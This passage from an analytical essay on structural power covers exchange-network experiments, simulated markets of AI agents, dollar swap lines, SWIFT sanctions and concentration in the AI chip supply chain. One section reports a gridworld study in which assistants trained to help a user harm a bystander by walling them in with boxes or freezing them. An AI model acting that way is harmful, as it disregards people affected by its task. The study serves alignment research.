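This is a serious problem for measuring power by the number of options. The value of an option to trade depends on the other party's options, which depend in turn on the options of people further away. A researcher who looked only at C's situation could not explain C's low earnings. The experimenter also created B's advantage by setting the rule of one deal per round. If everyone could trade with every neighbour, nobody would be left out, and B could not threaten to replace C with another partner.

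The form of exchange may also matter, even when the network stays the same. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compares negotiated exchange, in which people make binding agreements, with reciprocal exchange, in which they do each other favours without agreeing terms. It predicts that people with better alternatives will use their advantage less in reciprocal exchange. A laboratory experiment supported the underlying logic but only some of the specific predictions.

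### An assistant that gets in a bystander's way

Computer simulations let researchers vary the surroundings hundreds of times. Yang and colleagues did this to test their measure of bystander disempowerment in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. Each world in their main experiment is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walk towards their own goals, and when either reaches one, a new goal appears elsewhere. An assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and the bystander's interests play no part in its training.

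For the counterfactual comparison, Yang and colleagues used an assistant that acted at random in the same layout with the same people. They counted a layout as a case of disempowerment if the bystander's empowerment over an episode was lower with the trained assistant than with the random one.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability, and trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

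| What the assistant can do | Raise the user's empowerment | Help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Losses occurred in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts across all conditions, but in at most 56 per cent when the assistant was raising the user's empowerment. The choice of objective made a very large difference for the strongest assistant but no significant difference for the two weaker ones. Both objectives were tested on the same layouts, so the layouts cannot explain the gap.

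Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander will move at random, so the assistant that uses it has less reason to freeze the bystander. The explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on that arbitrary assumption, and a different one might have produced a different winner.

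Freezing someone is direct control, while moving boxes is closer to Strange's idea of structural power, because it changes where people can go without compelling them to go anywhere. In one layout, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow passage and then stood in it. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that blocked the way, because the user's goal never appeared there. This second case counts as disempowerment only because the assistant used for comparison acts at random and sometimes moves the box by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing.

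The percentages describe these grids and do not estimate how often AI assistants harm bystanders. The program that generated the layouts placed boxes around the user so that the assistant would have something to help with. A layout also counts towards the percentage however small the bystander's loss is. The definition refers to the assistant's actual behaviour, but the program estimates empowerment at each moment by looking three steps ahead and assuming that everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random. The estimate therefore reflects the position the assistant has left the bystander in better than it reflects what the assistant will do next.

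The bystander also never adapts. In training, both people follow a fixed method for finding the shortest path, and neither learns to avoid the assistant, bargain with the user or get an assistant of their own. Yang and colleagues assumed this to show that the problem arises even in a simple setting. Adaptation could reduce the loss if the bystander found a way round, or make it more permanent if the bystander gave up on part of the grid. This is a large omission for the study of structural power, because much of that power's effect comes from how people change their plans to fit a framework.

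As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried training the assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. The original kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached a goal. An assistant with this objective must know what every bystander can do, which would be unrealistic in an office, let alone a market.

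### Limiting one agent's power over another

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from the side of the agent who might suffer. They wanted teams of AI agents that could survive the failure or hostility of one member. Their measure of B's power over A is

A's expected reward if everyone behaves as usual − A's expected reward if B does its worst to A for one step

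B returns to its usual behaviour after that single step, but the damage may last. An agent maximises its reward minus λ times the power others have over it, where λ sets how much weight it gives to being vulnerable. In one small game, a player can choose a risky move that gives a reward of 3 but lets the opponent reduce it to 0, or a safe move that always gives 2. The risky move is worth 3 − 3λ, so the player prefers the safe one when λ is above 1/3.

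Their larger test is a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and every soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot in the middle, and each also has a private pot further away. In the time allowed, they can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other a private one, but only eight if both use their private pots. However, when one cook uses the shared pot, the other can spoil the soup by adding a single wrong ingredient, which nobody can take out.

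Agents trained only to make soup scored 104.9 on the task, and power over the two cooks, summed over the episode, was 217 and 204. When Li and Dennis added a direct penalty for power (λ = 0.25), the task score fell by a tenth to 94.4, while power fell to 86 and 77. Another method, which occasionally replaced a partner's action with a hostile one during training, gave similar results.

The two methods gave very different results when a mistake could be catastrophic. In a second version of the kitchen, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, and λ was 0.0001. With the direct penalty, the cooks gave up a tenth of their task score and kept the power over each of them below 140. With hostile actions, which now occurred about once in 10,000 steps, the average power over the two cooks was about 297,000 and 78,000, although it varied widely between runs. The agents saw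 too few disasters to learn from them reliably.

The cooks could protect themselves at little loss because each had a private pot nearly as good as the shared one. In the exchange networks, B's second partner is a similar fallback. Li and Dennis decided where the pots went, but in a real industry the firm that owns the shared resource might make the equivalent decision.

Their measure also has a drawback for studying frameworks because it compares what B does now with the worst B could do. An agent that is already doing its worst therefore has no power by this measure. The platform in the worked example would have power over developers under open terms and lose it by imposing closed ones. This makes sense as a warning of harm still to come, but it would poorly describe a firm whose harsh terms are already in force. The direct penalty also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier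 moment and replay it with a different action, which regulators do not have for an economy.

### Markets of AI agents

Large language models can now shop and bargain for people, so researchers can use them as traders in a simulated market and change its rules. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) describes five markets that differ only in their rules of exchange. In each, buyers earn the difference between what a good is worth to them and its price, and sellers earn the difference between the price and their cost. In one market, traders arrive in random order and can accept a standing offer, post their own or pass. In another, the program pairs buyers with sellers at random, and they trade only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price.

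The pairing rule can prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. If a machine is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 6, both could gain from any price in between. But if the buyer bids 7 and the seller asks 9, they don't trade, because each makes only one proposal. In the market with standing offers, another trader might have accepted either price. The payoffs are the same under all five sets of rules, so the design separates the effect of the rules from the effect of what people stand to gain.

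*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built mostly by Microsoft researchers, is a simulated market closer to an online platform. AI assistants represent customers, who might want a certain Mexican dish at a restaurant with live music, for example, and other agents represent the businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gains only if the purchase meets every requirement, and gains more if the price is low.

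The platform's search rule had a large effect on how well customers did. When an ideal search gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came very close to the best possible result for customers. Customers did worse with a more realistic search, in which assistants wrote their own queries and received pages of ten results, even though customers' preferences and the businesses' menus were the same.

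Longer lists often left customers even worse off. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. If each business on the list counts as an outcome, the same change raises a customer's options from 1.6 bits to 6.6. A measure that counts options would therefore treat the platform's longer list as a benefit to customers, even though their gains fell. Heitzig and Potham's metric, which allows for imperfect choices, could avoid this mistake.

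Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was, and tended to accept the first offer they received. When Bansal and colleagues tested the order of offers, the first was chosen between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and the third hardly ever, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. The platform could presumably remove this advantage by holding all offers and delivering them together, but no restaurant could make that change by itself.

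The order of search results mattered much less. Three leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their position on the list, though a small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the last one 57 per cent of the time for restaurants and 67 per cent for contractors. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may wait for a second offer, so the sizes of the effects are less likely to last than the finding that the effects of a platform's rules depend on how the agents using it behave.

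### A platform for freight

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market to examine what happens when many customers hand their decisions to similar models. An AI agent ranks the carriers that the platform displays, and the platform offers each load to them in that order until one accepts. Carriers have limited daily capacity, prices respond to congestion, and ratings build up as carriers make deliveries.

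The platform decides how many carriers each shipper sees. When the lists grew beyond about ten carriers, business became much more concentrated among a few of them, although the exact point differed between models. A longer list gives every shipper more choice, but if all the agents prefer the same carriers, it is also more likely to include them. A researcher would see many options on each shipper's list and would find the concentration only by looking at the whole market.

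The study then tested several ways to reduce concentration. Telling shippers how much capacity each carrier had left that day cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, which is what they gain from their deliveries after paying for them. Using models from different vendors, shuffling the lists and displaying which carriers were popular each had no clearly detectable effect. In this market, as in Magentic Marketplace with the leading models, the number of options the platform displayed mattered more than their order.

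The dominant carriers varied widely between simulated markets, even when their ratings were replaced with their true quality. Much of a dominant carrier's success was therefore luck in the everyday sense, and its large market share would be poor evidence that it had power over anyone. The platform carried no freight, yet its choice of what to display changed the results for every shipper and carrier. A researcher who measured only market shares would probably focus on a dominant carrier and miss the platform's influence.

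### From simulated traders to economies

AI traders may behave differently from the people they replace. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets with a 2011 experiment in which human subjects traded under the same four sets of rules. Human sellers who had any customers averaged about 1.5 to 1.6, while the AI sellers averaged between 2.5 and 4. A smaller share of the AI sellers traded at all. Human sellers' average profits were positive under all four sets of rules, but some groups of AI sellers made losses. The same rules therefore affected humans and AI agents differently, and some of the concentration in a market of AI agents may come from the agents rather than the rules. This matters less when the simulations are used to study markets in which AI agents will trade.

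Another difficulty is that the agents in Magentic Marketplace do not learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant never discovers that speed is profitable, and a cheated customer never goes elsewhere. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulation, TruthMarketTwin, that partly fixes this. Its buyers and sellers remember the market's history and their own results, and can change their behaviour from round to round. Sellers may advertise a better product than they have, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying.

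However, memory does not let traders change the rules. An agent in Magentic Marketplace can only search, send a message, propose an order, pay, or check for replies. It can't open a rival marketplace or organise the other customers to demand a better search rule. The oil-producing states did something similar when they founded OPEC, and they needed years to make it work. A simulation without such actions can show how a rule affects people who accept it, but not how long they will continue to do so.

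These experiments also don't include anyone who has to work to keep the power to set the rules. The researcher cannot lose customers, run out of money or be overruled by a court. The flying club comes closest to a real contest, because Levine and Plott were members who wanted particular aircraft, and the other members could in principle have objected to the agenda.

The experiments are also limited in size, because each contains only one market or committee and holds the rest of the economy fixed. A freight platform's real position might depend on a bank that lends to its carriers or a government that licenses their trucks. Strange's account of Marshall Aid depended on such connections. Experiments this small cannot test whether power in one structure carries over into another, which is the part of her theory that Norrlöf found least convincing.

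## Evidence from global finance: crises, networks and sanctions

Global finance is large enough to show whether power in one of Strange's structures carries over into another. Banks and governments keep unusually good records of what they lend, borrow and hold abroad. Crises and sanctions also sometimes change the terms on which everybody can borrow or pay, much as an experiment might, although nobody can rerun the same crisis under different rules.

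### The crisis of 2008

The collapse of American mortgage lending set off the largest shock to the world economy since 1929. Three of the five largest American investment banks disappeared as independent firms, and 23 European countries later had significant banking crises (Oatley, Winecoff and colleagues, *The Political Economy of Global Finance*, 2013). Many commentators expected American financial leadership to end.

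In the autumn of 2008, however, more capital entered the United States than left it, and the dollar rose. Investors who sold mortgage securities mostly bought other dollar assets.

Banks abroad also needed dollars urgently. Many had borrowed them for short periods to buy American assets that would take years to pay off. When lenders stopped renewing those loans, the banks' home central banks could not help much, because only the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can create dollars. It supplied them through swap lines, under which it gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two later reverse the trade at the same exchange rate. In the meantime, the foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its country and bears the loss if they fail to repay.

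Between December 2007 and October 2008, the Federal Reserve opened dollar swap lines with 14 central banks, which let them borrow dollars. The European Central Bank and the central banks of Britain, Japan and Switzerland could eventually borrow as much as they wanted. The lines for Australia, Canada, Denmark, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden had limits. Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea could each borrow up to $30 billion. Outstanding loans peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008. Iceland and Indonesia asked for lines but did not get them.

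The Federal Reserve's swap lines closely fit Strange's account of financial power. The Federal Reserve decided which countries' banks could borrow the dollars they needed, without telling any of those countries what policy to follow. A count of options would show a gain for South Korea, which received a line, and no change for Iceland, which did not. The difference between a country's options with a line and without one is a better guide to the Federal Reserve's power over both.

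However, the Federal Reserve was much freer to refuse dollars to countries whose shortages posed little threat to the United States. European banks that ran out of dollars would have had to sell American securities, which would have worsened the crisis in the United States. Refusing Iceland carried no such danger.

Politics seems to have influenced which countries received swap lines. *Enduring Structural Power* (Kotarski and Fichtner, 2025) cites research on the swap lines of 2008 and 2020 which found that countries politically closer to the United States were more likely to receive one, and that defence treaties helped explain the selection. This is some of the evidence that Norrlöf found lacking, because it connects the security structure with the control of credit. But it is only a correlation, and American allies also tend to have banks with close ties to American ones.

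### Cohen's leaderless diffusion

Benjamin Cohen, an American political economist who studies money, doubted that anyone was still in charge. He divided monetary power into autonomy, the freedom to act without giving way to outside pressure, and influence, the ability to shape what others do. In his view, autonomy had spread to more governments and from governments to private actors, but influence had not passed to a new leader, a pattern he called "leaderless diffusion". Rules came less from bargains among a few powerful states and more from the habits of a growing number of independent actors, so it became harder to say who governed the system.

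Cohen made this argument in 2008, before the worst of the crisis, but it also applies to what followed. The swap lines are much stronger evidence that the United States could rescue other countries' banks than that it could set the rules in ordinary times, when private banks had built up the dangerous debts without anyone directing them. East Asian governments had also responded to their own crisis in the 1990s partly by insulating themselves from global markets, which gave them autonomy but did not make them leaders.

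Autonomy is worth less if it fails in an emergency. South Korea had more than $200 billion in foreign reserves in October 2008 and still wanted a swap line. Cohen's distinction is a good one and also applies to formal measures. A central bank that builds up reserves increases its own options, which an option-counting measure could register, but this does not by itself change anyone else's options. The Federal Reserve's swap lines did change other countries' options, at least for the countries it chose.

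### Countries as points in a network

Researchers can study only a few decisions in one crisis, but they can use network data to compare the positions of many countries at once, including those that never asked for help. Oatley and colleagues treat countries as the nodes of a network, linked by the money that residents of one country have placed in another.

They built one network from the cross-border holdings of banks in 24 countries, and a second from the foreign shares and bonds held by residents of 68. In the second, they linked one country to another only if it kept more than 7.5 per cent of its foreign portfolio there. Argentina kept over 80 per cent of its portfolio in the United States and less than 1 per cent in Australia, so it is linked to the United States but not to Australia. Using percentages of each portfolio reduces the advantage a country would otherwise have just because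 its partners were large.

In-degree, the number of links arriving at a node, is the proxy for power. In 2009, 72 per cent of the countries had a link to the United States and 35 per cent had one to Britain. Half of the countries had no incoming links.

Oatley and colleagues attribute this lopsided pattern to two investor preferences. Investors prefer countries with reliable institutions and good regulation, and they also prefer markets where many others already trade, because buyers are easier to find there. The second preference can keep an established centre in place even after a rival has matched it in quality, so the pattern may hold for years and then change suddenly. Oatley and colleagues saw no such rival in 2013, since the euro area was in crisis and China restricted the use of its currency, so they expected the United States to remain at the centre.

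A country's position also affects how far its financial troubles spread. In 1982, 16 Latin American governments defaulted on debts equal to 147 per cent of the capital of the eight largest American banks, yet no large American bank failed because of them. After the Asian crisis of 1997, restructuring the banks cost between 15 and 50 per cent of a year's national output, but few banks outside the region failed. Excluding the Asian cases, Oatley and colleagues count 116 banking crises between 1975 and 2007, none of which became global, whereas the crisis that began at the centre did. However, the centre provides only one case, and it differed from the others in more than its location.

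A follow-up, *All Crises Are Global* (Bauerle Danzman, Oatley and Winecoff, 2017), argues that domestic policy alone cannot explain financial fragility, because booms and busts in world capital flows contribute to it. A government's options may therefore shrink because of borrowing and lending it had no part in.

### Other statistics for the same power

The 2013 network used data from soon after the crisis, when the crisis's full effects might not yet have appeared. Winecoff (2015), in *Structural power and the global financial crisis*, examined global banking again with methods that account for the size and direction of each link. The nodes are national banking systems, and prominence in the network stands for power. American and British prominence held up and even grew, while continental Europe's declined. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa did not enter the core.

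In 2013, Sean Starrs measured power by companies' shares of profits instead of using network analysis. He found that American multinationals still dominated most sectors and made by far the largest profits. His method quantifies Strange's argument about the Ford Motor Company, because it assigns production to the country whose executives direct it.

Jan Fichtner measured shares too, in 2017, but shares of different segments of finance. He found that Britain and the United States dominated trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on an interest rate, a currency or something else. Kotarski and Fichtner have since updated the study, using ten segments. They treat the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as one bloc, the Anglosphere, together with British territories such as the Cayman Islands. These are four of their results:

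| Share held by the Anglosphere | 2008 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Official currency reserves, by currency | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Cross-border bank lending | 43.5% | 46.0% |
| Cross-border bank borrowing | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Value of the world's stock markets | 46.9% | 59.0% |

The total in the first row held steady, but the US dollar's own share of reserves fell by just over five percentage points. Larger holdings of pounds and of Australian and Canadian dollars made up the difference. Whether American power held steady therefore depends on whether these countries should be counted together.

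Kotarski and Fichtner defend the bloc's total by pointing to decades of close cooperation in intelligence and defence. They also mention the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington threatened Britain with severe financial measures unless it called off its invasion of Egypt. The cooperation survived, but the threat shows that the bloc's members can use financial power against one another. The bloc therefore cannot be treated as a single agent, and its total would not reveal which members have that power.

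### Why a central position is not proof of control

Oatley and colleagues assume, based on network theory, that central actors have more influence than others. They do not test whether the United States got its way more often. The laboratory exchange networks are a reason for caution about this assumption, because the person in the middle of the line earned less than either neighbour.

The Cayman Islands are a hub in the banking network that Kotarski and Fichtner drew for 2023. Japanese and American lenders use bank branches there for almost $1.4 trillion of business. Luxembourg is a hub in the 2013 network. But nobody concludes that either government can tell the world's banks what to do. Much of the money is there because of low taxes and light rules, and it might leave if the rules changed.

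A country can host much of a market without controlling what is traded there. London handled 38 per cent of the world's currency trading in 2022, twice as much as the United States. But the dollar was on one side of 88 per cent of all trades worldwide, and no British authority can create dollars.

In-degree also counts money that others have placed in a country, which makes the country a debtor. A large debtor may have power over its creditors, since they cannot all sell without ruining the price, or they may have power over it, and in-degree is the same in both cases.

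A country can also benefit from its position in global finance without using power. In the summer of 2011, a dispute over the American debt ceiling raised the risk of a default, and a rating agency downgraded the government's debt. The government's borrowing costs fell anyway, partly because Europe's troubles made American bonds look safe by comparison. Congress had not planned this, so in Barry's terms it was luck, although political choices had created the institutions that made American bonds attractive.

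To infer control from centrality, a researcher has to identify someone who can change the terms of access to the hub and establish how much worse off others would be if they had to avoid it.

### SWIFT and the two uses of a hub

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, take up the first of these tasks. They build on Strange, accept that economic networks tend to form hubs, and ask which governments can use a hub against others. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries messages between banks, such as instructions for payments abroad. The money itself moves through accounts elsewhere.

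European and American banks set up the messaging system SWIFT in 1973 because they feared becoming dependent on one that a rival, the bank now called Citibank, was developing. They did not design it as a weapon. It began with about 500 firms in 22 countries, and each new member made it more useful to the rest. In 1997 the European Commission judged it a monopoly and made it open its membership more widely, which increased the banks' dependence on it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

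The first use of such a hub is surveillance. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch many people. An international anti-money-laundering body asked for SWIFT's records in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. American officials secretly used the data to trace terrorist finance until newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. European governments accepted it after some protest, in return for a share of the findings.

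The second use is the chokepoint effect, the ability to shut others out. In January 2012 an American pressure group called on SWIFT to expel Iran's banks because of the country's nuclear programme. The following month a Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT itself, and in March the European Union barred it from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected those banks, including the central bank. Lifting the ban later became a priority for Iran's negotiators and part of the 2015 nuclear agreement.

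The ban clearly hurt Iran, but nobody can say how much it contributed to the agreement. Iran was also under an oil embargo and other financial sanctions, and its government had several reasons to negotiate.

### What a state needs to use a hub

According to Farrell and Newman, to use a network hub for coercion, a state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can give the orders. If two jurisdictions share the hub, they may have to act together. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory, but it lacked an agency comparable to the US Treasury's sanctions office and acted only when its members agreed to do so under American pressure.

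On the internet, by contrast, the United States had many of the hubs but largely refrained from using them to cut countries off. American law gave officials few means of ordering internet companies to exclude people, and successive governments believed that an open internet served American interests. US intelligence agencies did use the hubs to collect data on a vast scale, drawing on technology companies, undersea cables and the exchanges where networks connect. A measure of network position would have given the United States much the same score for both uses.

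These conditions help apply Guzzini's distinction between power and governance. SWIFT's growth was governance while it only reflected thousands of banks' separate decisions to join, but it became a source of power for the governments that could give SWIFT orders. The Cayman Islands have a hub but little prospect of using it this way.

The events of 2018 fit the theory less neatly. The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement and threatened to restore the restrictions, while the European Union opposed them. SWIFT was based in Belgium, so shared jurisdiction should have given the Europeans strong influence over it. Yet it removed important Iranian institutions from its system, saying it was protecting the stability of global finance. It did so most likely because SWIFT and the banks that own it could not risk losing access to the United States and the dollar. If so, the control came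 less from SWIFT than from a second hub on which SWIFT depended, and anyone studying SWIFT alone would have misidentified its source.

### From a framework to a threat

Before the sanctions, SWIFT affected Iran's banks like everyone else's. They could use its message formats and follow its rules, or use a slower and less secure alternative. This was structural power in Strange's sense, if anyone held that power. In 2012 Western governments used the banks' dependence on SWIFT to demand a policy change from Iran in particular, which turned structural power into relational power.

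SWIFT was a routine system before it was used for coercion, the reverse of Strange's navicert example, in which a routine certificate grew out of naval force.

The sanctions also worked through third parties. Washington could threaten SWIFT, the organisation that connected Iran's banks to banks elsewhere, so it did not need to control Iran's banks itself. A researcher who examined only dealings between the United States and Iran would have found little trade to cut off, and might have concluded that America had few means of pressure left. The relevant cross-effect is the change that a decision about SWIFT would make to Iran's options. This effect existed in 2011, before anyone had made that decision, so in this respect a model of possible actions is better than a record of threats.

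### Whether use drives others away

A threat of this kind may work less well the more often a government uses it. Farrell and Newman predict that countries hurt by a chokepoint, or afraid that they will be, may try to leave the network or build another. Before the First World War, for example, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication. In 2014, after Western politicians discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT, President Putin said more and more countries were looking for ways to depend less on the dollar.

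In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT. China already had its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, which it intends as a substitute for SWIFT. Kotarski and Fichtner report that Russia, China, Turkey and Iran have tried to reduce their exposure to American sanctions by buying large amounts of gold and setting up their own payment channels.

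So far the dollar has lost little ground to its main rivals. Between 2008 and 2020 a large majority of countries increased the dollar's share of their reserves, and only a handful, including Russia, Turkey and Kazakhstan, worked to reduce it. The euro's share of world reserves fell from 26 to 20 per cent between 2008 and 2023, and the Chinese renminbi's has never risen above 3 per cent. Kotarski and Fichtner attribute this to the shortcomings of the alternatives. There is too little gold for every central bank that wants it, China limits the movement of money across its borders, and the euro area has no large common debt for foreigners to buy. A joint currency of the large emerging economies would need the support of both China and India, whose aims conflict.

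However, reserve shares are a poor test of whether the chokepoint still works. To withstand a sanction, a country needs a way to pay for essential imports, not a replacement for the dollar as the world's currency. A modest payment system with a few willing partners might be enough. In Cohen's terms, such a country would gain autonomy without gaining influence. Its escape might barely change global figures, in which the United States would still be at the centre.

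The allies could do far more damage to American power. Farrell and Newman, following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, regard the allies' departure as the most plausible way for the system to change, because European governments have authority over important hubs or could build credible new ones. European politicians began to discuss separate payment channels after the dispute over Iran in 2018, and American tariffs in April 2025 gave them another reason. That year, Kotarski and Fichtner found that only limited investment had moved from American to European stock markets, and they thought the Anglosphere's ties were much more likely to last than to collapse. But nearly all their data end in 2023, less than two years after the exclusion of the Russian banks and before the tariffs. They suggest repeating the study in about five years.

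## Who controls compute, and what export controls have shown

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. As with SWIFT, a government was using a chokepoint, this time in a physical supply chain. The controls are closer to an experiment than most of the evidence from finance, because they withheld one input from one large country, whose companies kept trying to build the same product as their American rivals.

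### The steps in the supply chain

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Factories use these machines to produce processors that other companies design, and most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to stacks of very fast memory. The finished product is an accelerator, a chip suited to the calculations AI models need, and most come from the American company Nvidia. Cloud companies install them in data centres and rent them out.

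Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated these steps were as of July 2026. The study uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, with which American antitrust agencies judge mergers:

index = 10,000 × the sum of the squared market shares

A monopoly scores 10,000, and the agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which gives a score of 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers that are grouped together in the data, so the true scores may be slightly higher. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for packaging and seven for cloud services.

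For accelerators and fabrication, Akimitsu gives only the largest share. The table adds the lowest index that such a share could produce.

| Step | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | at least 8,464 |
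| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,396 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft and Google together, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | Largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

Some of these figures have much better evidence than others, and Akimitsu grades them accordingly. The gallium figure comes from official statistics. The cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity, and the figure for models comes from a single service, OpenRouter, that passes customers' requests to different models. Taiwan's 92 per cent comes from a 2021 report, so it may be out of date.

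The scores also mix companies with countries, which can reverse the answer. When Akimitsu counts leading models by developer, the index is only about 490. Grouping the same models by country raises it to about 5,500, because nearly all come from the United States and China.

Akimitsu concludes that regulators pay most attention to models and cloud services, the least concentrated steps, while antitrust law can do little about the most concentrated ones. This is convincing as a description of markets, but a high concentration index does not show who can use a chokepoint. No other company makes machines like ASML's, yet ASML has never been free to sell them to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused the licences.

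Electricity does not fit the index, because the main obstacle is connecting to the grid. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a connection, up from less than two in 2008. China has built generating capacity so fast that *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) calls power China's advantage in AI.

Electricity cannot make up for missing chips, however. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that, by the research group Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The two ratios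 are not strictly comparable, since data centres also do ordinary computing, and published estimates of China's capacity differ fifteenfold. But the difference between them suggests that China is short of AI chips more than of buildings or electricity.

### Who owns it, where it stands and whose law applies

Suppose a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that an American company runs. Malaysia can regulate the data centre because it is on Malaysian territory. The United States can give orders to the operator and restrict the supply of new chips, because the operator and Nvidia are both American. A figure for "compute in Malaysia" would not show that either government could cut the developer off.

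*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates these layers by examining how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. It covers nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres. Only 132 of these had accelerators, spread over 33 countries, and only 24 countries had hardware suitable for training models. Most countries therefore have none of these providers' accelerators on their territory.

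Countries that pass it may still depend on foreign companies. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent by value. Among projects reported to involve AI, they operated 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent by value, although this is probably an underestimate because China publishes little about such projects.

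Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator of projects that made up 36 per cent of the value. The American share of the rest is about three-quarters. The data end in 2024, and investment is only a rough guide to computing capacity because land and labour costs vary by country. Even allowing for large errors, the figures undermine the idea that a government gains control of compute by having it built in its own country.

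Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. American suppliers have responded to foreign governments' worries by selling "sovereign" clouds, which promise more local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these products give customers more control over infrastructure and data, but often change how customers depend on the supplier instead of ending that dependence.

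Washington does not necessarily control every data centre that an American company runs abroad. A US order might conflict with local law, and a host government could seize the building, though it could not replace the chips inside.

### How cloud providers tie in their partners

Tan and Thelen (2025), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, explain how a few companies came to own so much of this infrastructure. Amazon started renting out servers in 2006. A price war between 2014 and 2016 helped drive out competitors, including AT&T, and left Amazon, Microsoft and Google well ahead. Basic servers earned them little, so they added services that customers would find harder to replace, such as databases, analytical tools and AI systems tailored to a customer's business. Amazon, for example, worked with Toyota on software that predicts when factory equipment will fail.

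Tan and Thelen contrast cloud providers with platforms such as Uber, which owns few physical assets, serves millions of consumers and dictates terms to its drivers. A cloud provider owns very expensive data centres, sells mainly to other companies and needs partners with skills it lacks. The products that software firms build on its cloud attract customers. Consulting firms such as Accenture move those customers' systems onto the cloud, and engineers study for certificates in a particular provider's technology.

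A provider may form close ties with a valuable partner by placing staff in the partner's offices, doing joint research with it, investing in it, or buying it so that no competitor can work with it. Smaller partners get less attention. At annual conferences, the providers announce upcoming hardware and features, and software firms plan their products accordingly.

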